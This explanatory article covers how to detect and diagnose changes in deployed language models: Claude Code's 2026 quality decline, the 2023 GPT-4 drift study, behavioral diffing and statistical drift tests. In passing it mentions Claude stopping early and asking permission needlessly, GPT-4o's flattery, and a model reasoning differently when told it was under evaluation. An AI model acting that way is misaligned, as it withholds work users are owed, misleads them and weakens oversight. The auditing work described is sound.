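A model retains nothing between requests, so the harness resends the conversation each time. This includes the model's earlier reasoning, which explains why it made its previous edits. The API caches recently processed input to save time and money, and deletes it after a period of inactivity.

On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to ask the API to leave out old reasoning when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The cached input would be gone by then, so leaving out the reasoning would reduce the amount of text to process. Claude Code was supposed to make this request once, but it repeated it on every turn for the rest of the session.

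Suppose Claude had written 40 blocks of reasoning before the user went to lunch. The first request after lunch was supposed to include only the latest block, and later requests to keep all the new ones. With the bug, Claude would write block 45 with only block 44 in view. It could still see its edits and commands, but not the reasons for most of them. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from the current turn.

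The bug probably also made some users reach their usage limits sooner than expected, which looked like an unrelated problem. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that removing reasoning invalidates the cache from that point on. The API therefore had to process much of the conversation again at each turn. This raised the cost of resumed sessions, which the change was meant to reduce, and Anthropic believes it is why those users reached their limits early.

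### The word limit

Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests found no loss of quality.

The line was released on April 16 with Opus 4.7, so anyone who moved to the new model that day got new weights and a new prompt at once. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 were a better comparison group, because they also got the line and their weights presumably had not changed.

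### Why it looked like one decline

Each change reached different users at different times, and the dates in the postmortem oversimplify this. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code shows that the April 7 release restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for those who paid through the API or a cloud service. According to Anthropic's release notes, individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got it back in version 2.1.117, one release after the version that, according to the postmortem, had resolved all three problems. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) also lists the change for these subscribers.

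The table below compares two hypothetical users of Opus 4.6 who keep the default settings and install updates promptly. One has a Max plan and often returns to old sessions. The other has a Team plan and starts a new session for each task.

| Period | Max user, old sessions | Team user, new sessions |
|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Medium effort | Medium effort |
| March 26 to April 6 | Medium effort, lost reasoning | Medium effort |
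| April 7–9 | Medium effort, lost reasoning | Normal |
| April 10–15 | Medium effort | Normal |
| April 16–20 | Medium effort, word limit | Word limit |
| April 21 until version 2.1.117 | Medium effort | Normal |

On April 8, the Team user could have reported that Claude Code had recovered while the Max user was still complaining that it forgot things. A company that pooled their reports would see a long, uneven decline with no clear start or end. Anthropic says it had trouble at first distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

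Some users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately rationing computing power. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company admitted demand had "stretched" its infrastructure but insisted that the faults had specific technical causes. Both can be true, because all three changes were meant to reduce waiting time or the number of tokens used, which also saves computing power. Tracing a fault to a component does not explain why the company changed that component. Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is also narrower than it sounds, since it knowingly accepted slightly worse results when it lowered the default effort.

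### Why staff could not reproduce the caching bug

The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's daily use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and automated tests rarely wait that long. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One, on message queuing, ran only on the servers that Anthropic's staff used. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

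When another change masks a fault, the number of tests needed to find it rises quickly. If a share *s* of test sessions is stale and the fault is unmasked in a share *u* of those, the chance that *n* sessions all look normal is

(1 − *su*)ⁿ

If both shares are 10%, an invented value, 50 test sessions have a 61% chance of revealing nothing. If the engineers make every session stale, the chance falls to about 0.5%. They could lower it further by switching off all other experiments, but they would first have to suspect that the experiments were involved.

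Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. This should help with experiments that run only inside the company, but not with the display change, which was also in the public version. It is also unclear how many users the bug affected, because Anthropic has published no figure and the display change may have protected most command-line sessions. If it did, the bug may account for a smaller share of the complaints than its severity suggests.

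Some customers normally worked in stale sessions, which Anthropic described as a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he wrote more prompts in them than in new ones.

### How the causes were separated

Claude Code sends its requests through the same API that other customers use, so if requests with fixed contents still got equally good replies there, the fault had to be in what Claude Code was sending. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API was unaffected, but doesn't say how. An unaffected API could still give worse replies if it was sent a faulty instruction. In the caching bug, the API correctly carried out such an instruction, and any customer who sent the same one on every turn would have got an equally forgetful Claude.

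The comparison could not show which part of the product was at fault. Anthropic ran ablations on the system prompt, as xAI had done with Grok, using a broader set of evaluations than it had used before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from the word limit for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic removed the limit. This evidence is reasonable but thin. With enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, and Anthropic doesn't report how many it ran or their sample sizes. Chance is less likely because both models showed the drop. Anthropic also writes that the line did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same line might be harmless in a different prompt.

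A drop this small is easy to miss. If the model normally solves 80% of its tasks and the 3% drop is in percentage points, an auditor needs nearly 3,000 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce that number.

Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the code changes that had introduced the caching bug. When given the repositories needed to understand the changes, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. By then the engineers already knew what the bug was, and Opus 4.7 had not been released when they fixed it. Anthropic doesn't report repeated runs, false alarms on harmless code, or whether Opus 4.7 would have succeeded without the extra repositories. But code review has an advantage for this kind of fault, because a reviewer can find it in the code without reproducing it,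 even when an experiment masks the behavior.

### What users' logs could show

Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 of her team's sessions. Claw Times reports that the average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. An automatic check for behavior such as stopping too early or asking for permission unnecessarily found no violations before March 8, then about ten a day until the end of the month.

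Cherny objected to a different finding, that the depth of reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. Claude Code had begun hiding the reasoning from users that month, which also kept it out of the transcripts stored on their computers. Someone analyzing those transcripts could therefore mistake unrecorded reasoning for a drop in reasoning. He also pointed to a real change on February 9, when Opus 4.6 began setting the length of its own reasoning.

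His objection does not apply to file reads, which are tool calls and not reasoning. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Laurenzo's findings as a close match for all three of Anthropic's causes, but the dates fit lower effort best. The violations began 18 days before the caching bug and more than a month before the word limit. Lower effort is also consistent with the drop in file reads.

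### Comparing the API with the product

An outsider could have run the same coding tasks through Claude Code and through the API, using the same model. The two would differ even in a normal week, because Claude Code adds its own prompt and tools, so the useful measure is how the gap changes over time. If *Q* is the share of tasks solved, the change due to the product is

(*Q*product, after − *Q*product, before) − (*Q*API, after − *Q*API, before)

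If Claude Code fell from 70% to 62% while the API fell from 66% to 65%, seven of the eight points would come from the product. A result like this in March would have been evidence against new weights and serving faults weeks before Anthropic's explanation, but it would have required measurements from February.

An auditor who set both sides to high effort, perhaps to be fair, would have removed the difference that users were complaining about. Leaving the effort unset would have revealed the difference, since the API's default for Opus 4.6 is high. But the API defaults to high for Opus 5 and medium for Opus 5.5, so an auditor who compares those two without setting the effort changes both the weights and the effort.

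Once the gap suggested that the cause was in the product, the auditor could have looked for the component responsible. Switching Claude Code back to high effort takes one command. An auditor can also read much of the system prompt, because it ships inside the program. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), a blog post comparing two versions, found that the prompt had shrunk from 188 lines to 169, and a public repository called *claude code system prompts* extracts the text from the program's code. An outsider could have found the word limit there, deleted it and run the tasks again. From April 16, Claude Code could also log the full contents of its API requests, so an auditor could resend a request with one part changed.

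InfoQ describes a Reddit user who reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic had removed the word limit. The phrases he quoted, such as "short and concise", are different from the 25-word rule, so both accounts may be true. InfoQ also treats the success of his workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the workaround countered five problems at once and he reported no controlled test.

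The comparison would almost certainly have missed the caching bug. A benchmark normally runs each task in a new session without an hour's break, and the API by default keeps all earlier reasoning for the affected models. To find the bug, the auditor would have had to pause mid-task for over an hour, then continue for several turns, in a session where the display change was not hiding it.

The word limit would probably have gone undetected too, because it lasted only four days. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that runs 50 coding tasks a day directly through Claude Code. To be statistically significant, a change in the pass rate has to be about 13.8 percentage points with one day's results, or about 2.3 points with 1,400 tasks. At 50 tasks a day, the tracker would need two to three weeks of results for a three-point drop to be significant.

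## The 2023 study of GPT-4's drift and how to describe a difference in behavior

A coding tracker's pass rate can show that a chatbot got worse, but not what it now does differently. A 2023 study of GPT-4 became famous because many readers overlooked this limitation. Users had complained for months that the model was getting worse, and some believed OpenAI had degraded it to save computing costs, which OpenAI denied. That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that some of GPT-4's scores had fallen sharply between March and June.

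### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

OpenAI's API offered March and June snapshots of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so Chen and colleagues could ask the old and new versions the same questions. They began with four tasks and added others in an August revision of the paper. The table gives some of the GPT-4 results.

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 prime numbers | Correct answers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
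| 50 easy programming problems | Replies that ran and passed the tests | 52% | 10% |
| 100 sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21% | 5% |
| 1,506 opinion-poll questions | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy at identifying prime numbers rose from 7.4% to 86.8%, while GPT-4's fell. The decline got more attention. Confino (2023) reported in Fortune that ChatGPT had gone from solving a simple math problem 98% of the time to 2%.

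All 500 numbers in the first version of the test were prime, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out. A model could therefore get a perfect score by always answering yes. Suppose a model ignores the number and answers "prime" with probability *g*. If a share π of the numbers is prime, its accuracy is

π*g* + (1 − π)(1 − *g*)

When every number is prime, π = 1 and the accuracy is *g*, so the test measures the model's default answer. If half the numbers are prime, the accuracy is 50% regardless of the model's default answer.

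Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers and found that it almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that nearly always answers "composite" would get the June score. The March score is harder to explain by guessing, because if that version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must also have got about 70% of the composites right. The two results probably disagree because Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, which a model might recognize as composite by a shortcut such as looking at the last digit.

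GPT-4's replies also shrank from an average of 821 characters in March to 3.8 in June, because it had stopped writing out its reasoning even though the prompt asked it to think step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed this but doubted that the reasoning had been worth much, because the March version typically listed the possible divisors and then, without testing any, declared that none worked. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to answer "No" first and then conclude from its reasoning that the number was prime, but the test counted the first answer.

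None of this shows that GPT-4 had lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires in its initial training, from its behavior, which fine-tuning can change cheaply and often. To show that a capability is gone, an auditor has to try several prompts and find that none of them works any more. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor said that users now needed slightly different prompts to elicit the same capability. Such a change can harm a company whose software depends on one fixed prompt as much as a lost capability would.

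### Code, capital letters and hidden changes

The fall in runnable code had a simpler cause, a change in formatting. The prompt asked for "the code only", but in June GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, probably so that it would display well in a chat window, and the whole reply was then not a valid program. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 52% of the March programs passed the tests, compared with 70% of the June programs. GPT-4 was apparently writing better code in June, although it followed the instruction less well.

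The word "apparently" is needed because the test had only 50 problems, so a rise from 52% to 70% means nine more problems solved. A standard two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions were equally good. The drop from 52% to 10% has a p-value below 0.0001, so chance is not a credible explanation for the formatting problem.

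Other scores in the study changed for equally small reasons. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, and the share of acceptable replies fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but capitalized the first letter of the answer. On questions that required searching Wikipedia through an agent built with LangChain, the score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In at least one of the March failures, GPT-4 had found the right answer but written it in a form the agent software could not read.

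A score can also stay nearly steady while many answers change. GPT-4's result on the medical exam fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers were different, so the June version had corrected some mistakes and made new ones. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of current models grade how relevant passages were to search queries, compared the grades with human ones, and found the same pattern. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human graders more often than version 3.1 did, yet it wrongly graded 5.7% of the cases that the older version had got right. The direction of a change can also depend on the prompt. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, agreement on one set of passages fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with one set of grading instructions but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with another.

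### The December hypothesis and sample size

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. One suggestion was that the model had learned from people to slow down before the holidays. Rob Lynch tested this on GPT-4 Turbo through the API, using one programming task and two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December. With 477 replies for each month, the average length was 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December (t-test, *p* < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷; quoted in Willison, 2023).

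A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. With *n* replies per group and a standard deviation *s* in each,

*t* = (mean₁ − mean₂) / (*s*√(2/*n*))

Lynch's p-value corresponds to a *t* of about 5.2 if the test was two-sided, so the standard error was about 41 characters and *s* about 630. The difference of 212 characters is therefore small compared with the ordinary variation between replies, and only a large sample could reveal it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% level, an auditor needs about

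*n* ≈ 16*s*²/δ²

replies per group, which is about 140 here. With 50 replies for each month, the chance is only about 40%.

CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the difference. Failing to reproduce it in a few dozen replies is weak evidence against Lynch's result, since a test of that size would usually miss an effect as small as his.

The more serious weakness is that Lynch used a single task. His 477 pairs of replies measure the effect on that task precisely, but the effect on other tasks might be larger, absent or reversed. Suppose an auditor uses *m* prompts and collects *k* replies to each prompt from both versions. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect from one prompt to another, and σ that of the replies to a single prompt. The variance of the estimated average effect is then

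(τ² + 2σ²/*k*)/*m*

More replies per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. Lynch had *m* = 1 and *k* = 477. Suppose, for illustration, that the effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 300 characters. His standard error for programming tasks in general would then be about 300 characters rather than 41, and a difference of 212 characters would not establish that replies to such tasks had changed in length.

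The experiment also compared two prompts, not two versions of the model. If ChatGPT's system prompt included the date, Lynch's result would mean its replies could get shorter without anyone editing anything. But a 5% reduction on one task is too small to explain complaints about laziness.

Chen and colleagues, like Guo, ran the same version twice to measure chance variation. Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of answers to opinion questions changed, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls these repeated runs the closest published counterpart to its own check for false alarms. It also criticizes several studies of drift for not stating their resolution, the smallest change they could have detected. One is a 2026 study by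 Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harm and help in long conversations had reversed.

### Multiple comparisons

Lynch compared two months, but a year has 66 pairs of months. If the date had no effect and someone tested every pair at the 5% level, about three pairs would look significant by chance. The same thing happens when an auditor compares two versions on many features, such as length, tone and the number of tables. With 20 independent comparisons and no real difference, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

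The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) use it in *You've Changed* to decide whether a model has changed in at least one of many features of its text. Even if Lynch had compared all 66 pairs of months, the threshold would be 0.05/66, or about 0.0008. His p-value is far below this, so multiple comparisons are unlikely to explain his result.

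Bonferroni's correction is strict, and an auditor with a hundred proposed differences may lose many real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *i* for which

*p*₍ᵢ₎ ≤ *iq*/*m*

and accepts the findings up to that rank. Here *q* is the share of false findings the auditor will tolerate, often 5%. For five tests with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure accepts the first three findings, whereas Bonferroni would accept only the first.

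### How behavioral diffing works now

Chen and colleagues chose their measures in advance, then had to read replies to learn what had changed. Newer methods of behavioral diffing start with the replies and have a language model propose the differences. These methods still depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to find general differences. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) grouped prompts by subject and looked for a difference within each group. Their prompts included statements about personality and values, questions about common misconceptions, and unfinished sentences about people and groups.

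Both versions then answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings. Kempf and colleagues collected one reply per prompt from each version. By the formula above, this is the most efficient way to measure an average difference. Collecting several replies per prompt helps when the auditor wants to know how a version behaves on one prompt, or how often its replies to the same prompt disagree.

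Next, a language model reads some of the paired replies and describes how they differ. In Pope and colleagues' system, it typically reads 20 pairs from one group of prompts and writes one hypothesis. The model will nearly always report some difference. If the new version happened to mention cooking in three of the 20 replies, the hypothesis might be that it tends to bring up cooking.

To guard against this, the auditor tests each hypothesis on pairs withheld from the model that proposed it. Pope and colleagues keep all replies to one prompt on the same side of the split, because two replies to the same question can be so alike that the test would not be independent. A second language model, the judge, receives the hypothesis and one reply, with no label showing which version wrote it. It scores how well the reply fits the description of one version or the other, from 0 to 100. If the hypothesis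 is useful, the two versions' replies should score differently.

Pope and colleagues check this with a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the two sets of scores, and then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all the hypotheses. They also report the AUC, the probability that the scores correctly order a pair of replies chosen at random, one from each version. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means they order every pair correctly.

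Kempf and colleagues show the judge both replies at once, in random order, and ask which one displays the behavior more, or whether neither does. From the verdicts they calculate two numbers:

frequency = (pairs where the judge picks either reply) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs where it picks the predicted version) / (pairs where it picks either reply)

Frequency and accuracy are useful for different purposes. One of their test models had learned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of 500 pairs, but an accuracy of 100%. A judge who was guessing would have had about a 1 in 130,000 chance of getting all 17 right. Earlier work often combined frequency and accuracy in a single score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behavior found in 10% of pairs with perfect accuracy then gets the same score, 0.1, as one found in every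 pair with 55% accuracy. A safety auditor would care much more about the first if it were harmful.

### VibeCheck and its successors

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) popularized this approach for comparing models. Its system describes each difference as an axis, such as "formal" to "friendly". GPT-4o proposes axes from small batches of paired replies, and two cheaper models judge which reply is higher on each axis. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. A verdict scores 1 if model A is higher, −1 if model B is higher and 0 for a tie, and the separability of an axis is the average score over all pairs. The system drops axes on which the judges barely agree or models A and B barely differ. It then tries to tell the two models apart using the remaining axes, and looks for new axes in the pairs it got wrong.

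On real conversations, VibeCheck's axes identified which reply came from Llama 3 70B and which from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus 80% of the time, compared with 72% for a preset list of axes. Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting, and commented less on ethics. Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's results with 200 human annotators' descriptions of how ChatGPT's answers differed from people's. VibeCheck found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts. Repeated runs can also produce different axes. VibeCheck discards weak axes by fixed cutoffs and does not correct for the number it tried.

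Pope and colleagues added that correction and tested their system on differences they had created. They added an instruction that gave a Gemini model one of 36 personas at a time. The system recovered the persona in every run, even though it used only prompts about other subjects. On average, 65% of the prompt groups led to a hypothesis that matched the persona.

They then examined three open models with weights changed by other training or editing methods. The most surprising result came from a Llama model that had received ten small edits to its factual knowledge, some of them about places such as Albania. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change. But in longer replies, the edited model often drifted to politics in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. The method costs about nine cents per hypothesis.

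Pope and colleagues warn against reading a validated hypothesis too literally. It helps a judge tell the versions apart, but some of its clauses may be false. For example, the hypothesis that the new model is "more cautious, more formal and less accurate" could pass validation even if the model is only more formal. An auditor can test each clause separately, but this requires more comparisons.

### Comparing replies by their features

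Another method uses a sparse autoencoder instead of a language model for the first search. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so a label might be "mentions of dogs". In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) feed the chatbots' replies to a separate open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of about 61,500 labeled features each reply activates. They then look for features that are active in a larger share of one chatbot's replies than of the other's. The method uses only the chatbots' replies, so it works even when their weights are secret.

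Jiang, Sun and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, on 1,000 prompts. With each generation, the models more often gave nuanced answers that acknowledged trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 on they offered personalized follow-ups. In their tests, their method, which compares features of the replies, found larger differences than asking a language model to compare the replies directly. The language model also cost two to eight times as much, largely because their method can reuse a reply's features in later comparisons.

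Kempf and colleagues compared an improved version of the language-model approach with the feature-based one and found them about equally accurate. They applied both to the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a September 2025 preview. Both methods detected more tables in the preview. The language model described them as a way to organize information, while the feature-based method registered more pipe and hyphen characters. They then counted the tables directly. The share of replies with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had not documented either change. A direct count is the best check available because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

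### Behavior that the prompts do not elicit

Diffing can describe only behavior that appears in the replies. Kempf and colleagues also tested a Gemma model that had learned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this and reported instead that the model's answers had become shorter and worse, a real side effect of the fine-tuning. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model any reason to reveal its assumption, and it seldom did even on those.

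Pope and colleagues tested a Llama model that had been fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter, and their results depended heavily on the prompts. With prompts about personality and values, none of 135 hypotheses passed, so an auditor who used only those prompts would have reported no side effects. With unfinished sentences about people and groups, about ten of 50 passed, revealing that the model now tended to leave blanks or get facts wrong.

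Rare behavior is a related problem. Participants in *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare a model's replies, looked at anywhere from a handful to hundreds of replies and considered rare outliers especially important for safety. A method that searches for common patterns will tend to miss them. More samples help if the behavior is merely infrequent, but not if it occurs only under conditions the auditor never creates, as with the Claude Code caching bug. By contrast, prompts in which users shared grand plans or angry feelings would probably have been enough to bring out the GPT-4o update's flattery.

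Even a correct description of a difference in behavior doesn't identify its cause. Pope and colleagues' system described personas that came from an added instruction in the same way as side effects that came from altered weights. Jiang, Sun and colleagues found that telling Gemini 2.5 Flash in its system prompt that it was under evaluation made structured reasoning 19 percentage points more common. An auditor who knew only that the newer replies were more structured might easily have attributed the difference to training.

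## Statistical tests that detect a change in a live API

Behavioral diffing requires hundreds of replies and a language model to read them, which makes it too expensive to run every hour. An auditor watching for unannounced changes needs a cheaper test that only detects whether an endpoint's behavior has changed. Several research groups have built such tests since 2024, and the cheapest costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

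### The two-sample problem

Let P be the distribution of an endpoint's replies to some fixed prompts in one period, and Q the distribution in a later period. The auditor has only a sample of replies from each and must decide whether P = Q, which statisticians call a two-sample problem. A test reduces the two samples to one number, the test statistic, which tends to be larger when the distributions differ. The auditor then needs to know how large it can get by chance when P = Q.

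A permutation test estimates how large the statistic could be by chance, without any theory of how language models behave. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the auditor pools all the replies, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the statistic is at least as large as the real one. An auditor who reports a change only when the p-value is below 0.05 will raise a false alarm in about 5% of tests where nothing has changed. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size.

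Choosing the statistic is the hard part. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 10^255 possible 50-token replies. Two samples of a few hundred replies may not share a single reply even when the same model wrote both, so a test that counts identical replies has little power.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare replies position by position instead. Their measure of similarity, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

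*k*(*y*, *y*′) = Σᵢ 1{*y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ}

The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which sets the similarity within each sample against the similarity between the samples:

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here *y* and *y*′ are two old replies to the same prompt, and *z* and *z*′ are two new ones. If nothing has changed, an old reply resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the MMD is zero. Suppose every reply is "yes" or "no", and the old version answers "yes" 80% of the time and the new version 50%. Two old replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two new ones with probability 0.5, and an old and a new one with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

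With this kernel, the MMD of longer replies is the sum of such differences over all positions, so it can miss a change in which words occur together. If the old version writes "black cat" and "white dog" equally often, and the new one writes "black dog" and "white cat" equally often, each position has the same mix of words in both versions and the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this risk because the kernel needs few samples to detect the changes that providers usually make.

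In the simulations, the model continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, giving an average of ten replies per prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4% against versions of five models that were quantized or had a hidden watermark in their text. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the prompts were Wikipedia text. An auditor can therefore detect new training without guessing its subject. Describing what the training did is much harder, as the poorly chosen goblin questions showed.

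Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints that served four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so P could come from a trusted copy instead of an earlier period. To be fair to the providers, the researchers flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the model at both full and 16-bit precision. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's. No audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its replies resembled one another more than the reference model's did, which either a different sampling setting or different weights could explain.

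A pass in this audit was weak evidence that an endpoint was unmodified. Commercial APIs often return text without marking the tokens, so the audit compared characters, which costs power. In the matching simulation, the test caught a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B every time but an 8-bit version only 7% of the time. Together AI had disclosed that it quantized models, yet its endpoints passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together AI, a connection the paper declares.)

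Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later tested the method in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found the same weakness. Its power stayed below 20% against quantized versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It did better with 70-billion-parameter models, but only if most requests reached the quantized version. When a fifth of requests did, the test detected the change no more often than it raised false alarms. The misrouting of Claude requests in August 2025 peaked at 16%, so a test of this size could have missed it unless the faulty servers altered replies far more than quantization does.

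### Log probability tracking

A reply shows only which tokens were sampled, but some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these values to test whether a model has changed. The auditor sends the single letter "x" as the prompt and requests one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

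These numbers fluctuate slightly between identical requests, for the reasons that Thinking Machines explained, so the auditor cannot simply check whether they are equal. The test averages them over *N* requests from each period. If a token is missing from one response's list, the test assigns it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. The statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new means over all *n* tokens seen:

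*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*ā*ᵢ(old) − *ā*ᵢ(new)|

A permutation test then gives the p-value. Suppose three tokens have mean log probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the old sample and −0.55, −1.10 and −3.15 in the new one. These differ by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so *S* is 0.10. If the log probabilities vary much less than this between requests, ten requests from each period are enough to establish a change. The most likely token's probability has fallen only from 61% to 58%, so an auditor who counted how often that token appeared would need more than 4,000 replies from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

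One prompt is enough because most changes to a model affect all its outputs a little. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, did only about 1% better than the shortest.

### AUC and cost

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them for between 1 and 512 steps, deleting some of the weights, or adding random noise to them. They scored each method by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of real changes detected against the share of false alarms as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that the statistic is higher for a random pair of different versions than for a random pair of samples from one version. For example, if three comparisons of a model with itself give 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, and three comparisons with altered versions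 give 0.04, 0.06 and 0.09, the altered version has the higher value in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUC is 0.89.

| Test | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities after "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Small benchmark | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

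The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and one round of queries an hour. Each test compares ten rounds with ten others, so at this price the auditor gets a continuous record but may wait some hours for a result. The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, and the clearest difference between them is price. Equality testing scores lower here than its 77.4% power might suggest because many of the alterations were tiny. When weights were deleted at random or by size, log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with one weight in 1,024 removed. The algebra questions needed one in 16 removed to reach the same AUC, and equality testing needed half.

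All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the change. In one model, a single step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as a LoRA step, and LoRA needed 256 steps to move them as far as one ordinary step. But they used the same very low learning rate, which affects how far each step moves the weights, for both kinds of fine-tuning. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes LoRA training with a learning rate a hundred times higher, and its test detected the change within one pass through 500 examples. The difficulty therefore concerns very small updates, and a provider who uses LoRA to change a model's behavior noticeably will probably change its outputs enough to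 detect.

### Border inputs

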